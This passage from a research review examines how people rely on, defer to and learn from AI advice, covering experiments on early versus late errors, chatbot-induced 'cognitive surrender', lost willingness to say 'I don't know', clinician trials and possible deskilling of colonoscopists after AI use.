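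The decline shows that repeated opportunities to delegate do not always lead to more delegation. It does not isolate the effect of using the algorithm, because players chose whether to adopt it and even those who refused it gained experience of the game. In the video experiment by Chiatti and colleagues, intended delegation rose over seven tasks, and nearly half of the participants never learned that the AI's answers were right. Different feedback may explain why the trends went in opposite directions, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

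### Early and late errors

An error seems to reduce people's reliance on an algorithm more when it comes early. In two experiments, *When Algorithms Err* (2023) compared a large error made soon after people started using a predictive algorithm with one made after they had used it for some time. The early error caused a substantial and lasting drop in reliance, whereas the late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. When people had more control over how they used the predictions, the timing no longer made a significant difference.

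Bayes' rule explains part of this pattern. In the earlier example, one error lowered a person's belief in an assistant's accuracy from 70% to 63.6%. If that person had first seen 20 correct answers, their belief would have risen to 90%, and an error would then have lowered it only to 87.1%. An early error should therefore cause a larger immediate drop than an error after many correct answers.

Under Bayes' rule, though, the drop should not last. Someone who sees one error and then 20 correct answers should also end up at 87.1%, because the evidence is the same in either order. People may fail to recover because they update too slowly, as they did in the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, or because the first error affects how they interpret later answers. Outside the laboratory, they may also stop using the assistant and never see its later successes. Users who see no errors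 at first keep using it and collect more evidence, so early overestimates of its accuracy can be corrected more easily than early underestimates.

A student experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance found a different order effect on trust ratings. People rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, perhaps because the late error was still fresh in their minds. But the groups did not differ in how much weight they gave the advice, and many participants may not have noticed the errors, so this is weak evidence against the other study.

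In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), an experiment with robots that failed repeatedly, people's trust depended on how severe the latest failure and the one before it were. A failure's position in the series had no significant effect. Similarly, a user might tolerate several clumsy sentences from an assistant but stop asking it about medicines after one dangerous answer.

### Experience with AI in general

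Long experience with AI might teach people when to rely on it, even if they do not get feedback on every answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for this effect in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was correct.

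Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. After advice from the algorithm, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25% for moderate scores and fell to 16% for the highest. They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this view, novices distrust AI, people with some experience rely on it too much, and those with the most experience are better calibrated.

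The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. A changed answer counted as a switch whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants got only 53% of the aircraft right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an aid that the researchers sometimes described as extensively tested. The fall at the top of the 0-to-1 scale also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31.

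The survey also compared people with different backgrounds at one time, rather than following them as they gained experience. It took place in 2022, when few people had used a modern chatbot. A person who knows how to program or has read about AI may react differently from someone who has asked an assistant for advice every day for a year.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets knew more about AI and changed their answers less often (14% of cases, compared with 23%). They were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

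Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52%. Someone who is usually right has less reason to change an answer, whatever they know about AI. However, Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

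People may become less careful after using a system that is always right, perhaps because no errors remind them to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### How often chatbot users find out

The evidence suggests that people go back to making decisions themselves when they can see both that an answer was wrong and that the AI was responsible. In the lottery experiment described earlier, people who had delegated to the expected-value algorithm did not abandon it after winning nothing, perhaps because they understood this was bad luck. Even a clear error may have little effect if people can adjust the output or have already seen many good answers.

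Nobody seems to have measured how often everyday chatbot use meets these conditions. The frequency probably varies a great deal by task. A programmer who runs faulty code may see an error message within seconds, and a cook can taste whether a recipe worked. But someone who asks what a clause in a lease means may never learn that the explanation was wrong. Jones and colleagues note that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, and warn that many subjects provide no timely feedback.

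Even when the outcome is clear, its cause can be hard to identify. A person who accepts a job on an assistant's advice and dislikes it will not know how the alternative would have turned out. They may blame the employer, or themselves for leaving something out of the prompt. If they asked only for arguments on both sides, the assistant may not have given an answer that could be wrong.

Simple arithmetic shows how far undetected errors could distort a user's impression. If someone assumes that every answer is correct unless they discover otherwise, then:

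apparent accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of errors discovered)

Suppose an assistant gets 10% of answers wrong and the user notices one in five of those errors. The user will find two errors in every 100 answers and conclude that the assistant is right 98% of the time. If the assistant got 30% wrong, the user would still think it was right 94% of the time.

Undetected errors also delay the first bad experience. With the better assistant, the user would notice their first error after about 50 answers on average, compared with about ten if they noticed every error. By then, they would have seen dozens of apparently good answers, and the results on early and late errors suggest that their reliance would fall only briefly.

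## Accepting an answer without checking it

The number of an assistant's errors that a person discovers depends partly on what they do between reading an answer and acting on it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often people adopt wrong answers from language models, mostly by ensuring that some of the answers were wrong.

### From reading an answer to adopting it

A wrong answer is easiest to catch if the person already has a view of their own. Someone who asks how much notice they must give under their lease, and vaguely remembers two months, will hesitate if the assistant replies "one month". Someone who remembers nothing has no conflict to notice. Even a person who hesitates then has to decide whether it is worth getting the lease out and reading it. One way to decide is to compare the effort with the expected benefit:

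benefit of checking = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake

Suppose the assistant gets 5% of such questions wrong, reading the lease would reveal four errors in five, and giving the wrong notice would cost £1,000. Checking is then worth £40 on average, which is more than most people would charge for ten minutes of reading. If the mistake would cost only £10, checking is worth 40p, and accepting the answer is sensible. A person who mistakenly believes the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time will value checking the £1,000 question at £8 instead of £40, and so may check too little even if they weigh the effort carefully.

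People defer more to an AI if they see its answer before they have formed a view. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Both groups deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. Fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Xu thinks experts can test an explanation against what they know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

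Deferring to an AI can still improve accuracy if the AI is usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but those who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

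The trial also showed that a user's initial view can influence the AI. Clinicians who answered first gave the AI their diagnoses along with the case, which it was supposed to analyse independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. When an assistant agrees with a view the user has already shared, its agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the user may suppose.

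### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how far people's accuracy depends on the accuracy of a chatbot they are free to ignore. Their three experiments and a small online replication covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, reworded because many people have seen the originals. Each question on the test has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

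Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window as much as they liked while answering the questions, and they typed in their own final answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The researchers chose at random which questions it would get wrong.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked without it. Those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Participants with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers overall (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half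 the time.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. If the whole loss came from the questions where they consulted it, about 27 in every 100 of these consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one (14.3 / 0.528). Participants followed the wrong advice in about 80 of every 100, and in most of those 80 they would probably have been wrong without it.

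In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They consulted the chatbot no more often than people with unlimited time (on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% and 74.6%). The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a question that everyone had to answer without AI. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with a time limit got 71.3% of questions right when the chatbot was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong.

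To test whether a reason to be careful would help, the third experiment gave half of its 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones (92.2% against 87.6%). So they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

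| Third experiment | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants with pay and feedback got more questions right in every column, including the one question they answered without AI. Their accuracy was 19 points lower with wrong advice than without AI, compared with 12 points lower in the control group. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, but it suggests that bad advice still considerably reduces careful people's accuracy, partly because they would have gotten more questions right without it.

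### Does "cognitive surrender" need a third system?

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer uncritically. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a limited task, such as a sum on a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the result. Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Nave as saying that in surrender the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it as their own without realising it.

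Shaw and Nave explain cognitive surrender by extending a common theory in psychology that divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. They add System 3, which is reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts System 3's answer with little or no deliberation.

In trials where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its advice 73.2% of the time, which was counted as surrender. They rejected the advice and gave the correct answer 19.7% of the time, which was counted as offloading. In the other 7.1% of trials, they rejected the advice but still got the answer wrong.

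These categories describe people's answers, and the researchers had to infer how people reached them. Someone who thought hard about the bat and ball, settled on ten cents and then asked the chatbot to confirm it would count as having surrendered. Someone who rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the problem alone would still count as having offloaded it. The experiments also did not test the implication in Nave's description that people forgot whose answer it was. Participants had to open a chat window to get the advice, so they may have known that the answer was the chatbot's.

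*Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, a critique of two-system theories, finds no solid ground for assuming that certain responses are beyond intuition and require deliberation. If that is right, a correct answer does not prove that someone deliberated. The critique also questions existing explanations of how people switch from intuition to deliberation. Shaw and Nave's theory adds a third system but does not settle that question, because it still relies on people noticing conflict or uncertainty before they start to deliberate.

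Older ideas about effort and trust can explain most of the results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) accounts for overreliance with the usual two systems, in which quick thinking takes shortcuts and careful thinking costs effort. Paying people makes that effort more worthwhile, and showing them errors gives them reason to trust the chatbot less. Both should lead people to reject more wrong answers, and they did. Trust also predicted behaviour. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher. (Participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected the ratings.)

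Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps to separate surrender from ordinary trust. If people deferred only because they thought the AI was accurate, seeing its errors should weaken their deference. Their deference did weaken, but many still followed wrong answers. However, participants had little chance to learn, since someone who consulted the chatbot on half of the questions saw only about three of its answers. Under the earlier Bayesian formula, a person who began 90% sure that any given answer would be right, with a prior weight of 10, would still be 83% sure after one correct answer and one error.

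A stronger test, which none of the three experiments included, would give other participants the same answers from a human adviser or a printed answer sheet. If people adopted those answers just as readily, the results would not require a special system for AI. If they adopted the chatbot's answers more readily even when they thought all the sources equally accurate, effort and trust would not be enough to explain the difference. Cognitive surrender is a useful name for adopting an answer without scrutiny, but the evidence so far does not require a third system. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not always irrational, since deferring to a better source can be the best choice.

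### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people who do not know the answer to a question still decline to give one when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or say they did not know.

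The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. People queried it live in the first experiment, and the later experiments showed people wrong answers it had given in the first. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often a good assistant would be wrong about films.

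In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also compared people with and without money at stake. Those with money at stake gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

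| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 (automatic) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 (automatic) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three pairs of groups with nothing at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people using the AI must therefore have given a wrong answer when they already had the right one or would have reached it on their own. The scoring probably exaggerates the loss a little. For a question about which vehicle a character drives, "a car" counted as correct, but people who copied the model's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, were marked wrong.

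Having money at stake made people consult the AI less (on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 in the fourth experiment) and answer more accurately when AI was available. But they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI, and most of their answers were wrong. Based on the averages in the third experiment, people with money at stake would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

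Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when a fluent answer is available, people set a lower threshold for how much they need to know before responding. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the threshold stays the same and people become more confident. When a right answer earns ten cents and a wrong one loses ten cents, answering makes sense if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, average confidence among people with money at stake was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. People with AI therefore had good reason to answer, given their confidence, but they were wrong to trust this AI on these questions. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet separate trust from a lower threshold, or from a feeling of certainty produced by the answer's fluency.

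These experiments also differ from classic studies of automation bias in what people could check. People can work out the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem from the question itself, as they could from the gauges in Skitka's flight task. The film questions gave no such evidence, so people could compare the AI's answer only with their own memories. Someone who had never seen *Momo* and accepted the wrong colour was overconfident, but did not ignore contrary evidence. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers.

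### Doctors and medical students

Professionals may be more careful in their own field, but training does not fully protect them from accepting wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

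According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. Blinded reviewers scored the reasoning at 84.9% for physicians with error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those with some flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the flawed ones may have been around 28 points.

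The physicians could have caught the errors from the case descriptions or the other resources, so the trial is a closer match to automation bias than the film questions are. But no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. The physicians had 20 hours of training and still missed some errors. Because all of them had the training, the trial also cannot show whether it helped.

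In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Those who had done worst at first improved most.

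The pilot had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. Students might have improved just by thinking about the case a second time, and those with the lowest first scores had the most room to do so. Hayden and colleagues found that students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, but a student who changed their ranking after reading the AI's answer was right to call it influential. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have to ask them whether the AI had helped.

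### Why planted errors do not give a rate of harm

Researchers plant errors because a good assistant might make too few for them to study. Planted errors show how people respond to a wrong answer, but the harm from ordinary use also depends on how often answers are wrong, and on how much people gain from the right ones. The first experiment by Shaw and Nave illustrates the difference. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer to a share *e* of the questions, and people respond as they did in the experiment, then:

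average accuracy = (1 − e) × 71.0% + e × 31.5%

People in the experiment followed four in five wrong answers, but the results suggest that they would still gain from a fairly poor chatbot. They got 45.8% of the questions right without AI. They would get about 51% right with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and 69% with one that was wrong 5% of the time. The chatbot would have to be wrong about 64% of the time before access to it made people less accurate on average.

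This calculation assumes that people respond to wrong answers the same way however rare they are. But people might be less careful with an assistant that is nearly always right, as the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests, and so follow a larger share of its errors. Natural errors may also be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. And an average can hide serious harm, because one wrong answer about a drug dose may matter more than many correct answers about trivia.

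The trial by Everett and colleagues did not depend on planted errors. Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis could then revise their answers, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These figures are closer to a rate of harm, but they still come from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that most randomised evidence uses such cases or structured tasks, whereas doctors in live consultations are still gathering information.

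*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that tested whether doctors directly adopted text from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers compared notes by doctors who had PreA's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors could still have followed an occasional wrong suggestion, which would hardly show in a comparison of all the notes.

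### Does following rise or fall with use?

Most of these studies recorded whether people adopted the answer in front of them, not whether using the AI led them to consult it again. Shaw and Nave let people decide on each question whether to open the chat, as did Marcoccia and colleagues in four of their five experiments. But they reported consultation as an average over the whole session, and an average of about half the questions is consistent with use that rose, fell or stayed level.

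In their main text, Shaw and Nave do not analyze whether people followed the chatbot more or less as the session went on. They describe their results as a snapshot and ask whether trust grows or weakens with experience. Some people used the chatbot much more than others. In the experiment with a time limit, 170 of the 485 participants used it once or never. These differences could reflect lasting preferences, or early choices that people then repeated.

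Their design could still provide a good test of later delegation. The chatbot was randomly right or wrong on each question, so researchers could compare people who consulted it and got a correct answer with those who consulted it and got a wrong one, and see how often each group consulted it on the next question. A difference would show that whether one answer is correct affects the next decision to ask. The third experiment would be the most informative, because half of its participants learned immediately whether their answers were right. To estimate the effect of consulting at all, researchers would also have to randomly assign who consulted the chatbot first.

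*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a 2023 review, describes a study that varied the order in which physicians received correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect their tendency to accept later ones. This is some evidence against the idea that doctors become less careful after a run of good answers, but the suggestions came from an older diagnostic aid, not a conversational assistant.

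In the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, 27 radiologists received correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show whether those suggestions made the radiologists more likely to accept the later wrong ones.

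Everett and colleagues surveyed clinicians before and after they worked with the AI. The share open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99%. All of the clinicians had used the system by the second survey, so there was no comparison group. Being open to AI in general also doesn't show that a clinician would choose it for the next patient.

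## How AI use affects willingness and ability to decide alone

People who consider using an AI again are comparing it with working alone. The explanations so far have mostly concerned what people expect from the AI. Earlier use could also change the alternative, by making independent work feel harder or by making people worse at it. Someone who weighs effort against quality will delegate a decision if:

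effort saved by delegating > (chance of deciding well alone − chance that the AI decides well) × value of deciding well

Suppose a tenant has to decide whether to accept a rent increase or negotiate, and the right choice is worth £50 to her. She thinks she has an 85% chance of deciding well and the assistant has an 80% chance, so her own judgment is worth £2.50 more. Asking the assistant would save effort that she values at £2, so she decides alone. After a month of leaving such questions to the assistant, the effort saved may feel like £3, or her own chance of deciding well may drop to 83%, reducing her advantage to £1.50. Either change would lead her to delegate, even though the assistant has not improved.

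### Solving problems after losing the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published in April 2026, reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people received 15 fraction problems. The researchers gave 191 of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, while the other 163 worked alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

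The sidebar then disappeared without warning, although the researchers had mentioned in the opening instructions that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems. Everyone did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers measured persistence by the share of problems skipped.

A flaw in this experiment probably exaggerated its results. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with exclusions for failing an attention check, this removed 43 people from the group working alone and only six from the AI group, which may have left more weak solvers in the AI group.

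The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the assistant. In the third experiment, 201 people answered five reading comprehension questions with or without the assistant, then three alone. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

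| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the assistant solved fewer problems in all three experiments. The evidence that they gave up sooner is weaker. The second experiment was the largest and avoided the flaw in the first, but its difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference in the reading experiment was statistically significant, but it is based on roughly 20 skipped questions in one group and a handful in the other. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

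Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so the solve rates reflect both effort and ability. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the fraction problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%. The corresponding figures for reading are 83% and 90%. Skipping therefore explains only part of the gap in solve rates.

The researchers suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and delegating more attractive. They call this self-reinforcing, but they did not ask participants how hard the work felt or offer them the assistant again. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, starting with a chatbot did not significantly change how much effort people expected it to save, which is some evidence against this explanation. People may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a tool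 that had supplied complete answers, a much greater loss than the control group's few worked examples.

### People who asked for direct answers

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked it for answers, and these participants had the worst results.

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved at the end | Change since the first test | Skipped at the end |
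|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| No assistant available | 277 | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

The experiment does not establish that asking for answers causes the harm and asking for hints does not, because the researchers randomly assigned only access to the assistant and participants chose how to use it. People who found fractions difficult or dull had more reason to ask for answers, and they would probably have done worse on the last three problems anyway.

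People who had access to the assistant but did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although both groups worked alone. This is probably because people who were already good at fractions saw no need for help. Differences between people who used the assistant and those who did not may therefore partly reflect prior skill.

The researchers point out that the groups did not differ significantly on the first test, but that test had only three one-step problems, and two of the three final problems took several steps. People who can all add two fractions may still differ in how well they do longer calculations.

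The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable, but it cannot show which users did worse because of the AI. AI access lowered the solve rate by six percentage points on average. If it affected only those who asked for answers, their solve rate fell by about ten points (6 / 0.61). If it affected everyone who used the assistant equally, their solve rate fell by about seven points (6 / 0.88). To find out which estimate is closer to correct, researchers would have to randomly give some people an assistant that supplies answers and others one that gives only hints.

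### Lost skill or missed practice

A lower score after using AI does not necessarily mean that someone has lost a skill. The control group in the fraction experiments had practised on 11 or 12 problems, while many people with the assistant had copied answers. One of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one. People in the AI group could have been as good at fractions as when they arrived and still have done worse than people who had just practised. To distinguish lost skill from missed practice, the experiments would have needed another group that spent the time on something unrelated.

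Missed practice is still a loss for someone who is trying to learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. That study did not assign AI use at random.

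Other tasks have given different results. The same paper cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues on a decision-making task with changing conditions. AI helped people while they had it, but the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards and no lasting gain. The type of help may matter too. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) cites work on chess by Poulidis and colleagues, who found different effects depending on whether the AI told people what to do or only directed their attention.

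### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Doctors could lose a skill through lack of use. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marked suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

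The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their career. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

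The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. One large change was the suspension of Poland's national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have examined each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

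Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences between the patients. They argue that detection should have risen because the second group included more men, who have more adenomas. But the second group was also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and patients aged 60 or over had about 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. The adjustment for age used only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. For more than a third of patients, the records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy. In the expert commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) concludes that differences between the patients probably still affected the results.

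In the colonoscopies done with AI in the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also less than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. The figures are consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas, which would lower detection both with and without AI. They are also consistent with doctors losing skill and the AI only partly making up for it.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and the researchers think it unlikely that the skills of such doctors would otherwise change much in a few months. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors lost effort or attention, which might return quickly once the AI was permanently removed.

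A later Norwegian trial is consistent with a temporary effect or no effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

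| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

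### Repeating the AI's mistakes

Using an AI can also change a person's judgment without making it generally worse. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient was ill, and for the other half, a majority of light cells did. Each picture appeared below an AI's diagnosis, which was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and right for every other mixture.

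In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 pictures with these labels and then 25 without them, while another 99 people worked alone throughout. In a second, 197 people each classified 40 pictures with the AI and 40 without it, in random order. Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the test with 243 people in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. They warned some participants beforehand that AI can be biased and make mistakes, and made the AI wrong about pictures with 60% dark cells instead. The table gives the share of errors on the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

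| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, first | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, second | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, second | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026 | AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| 2026 | AI with warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| 2026 | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

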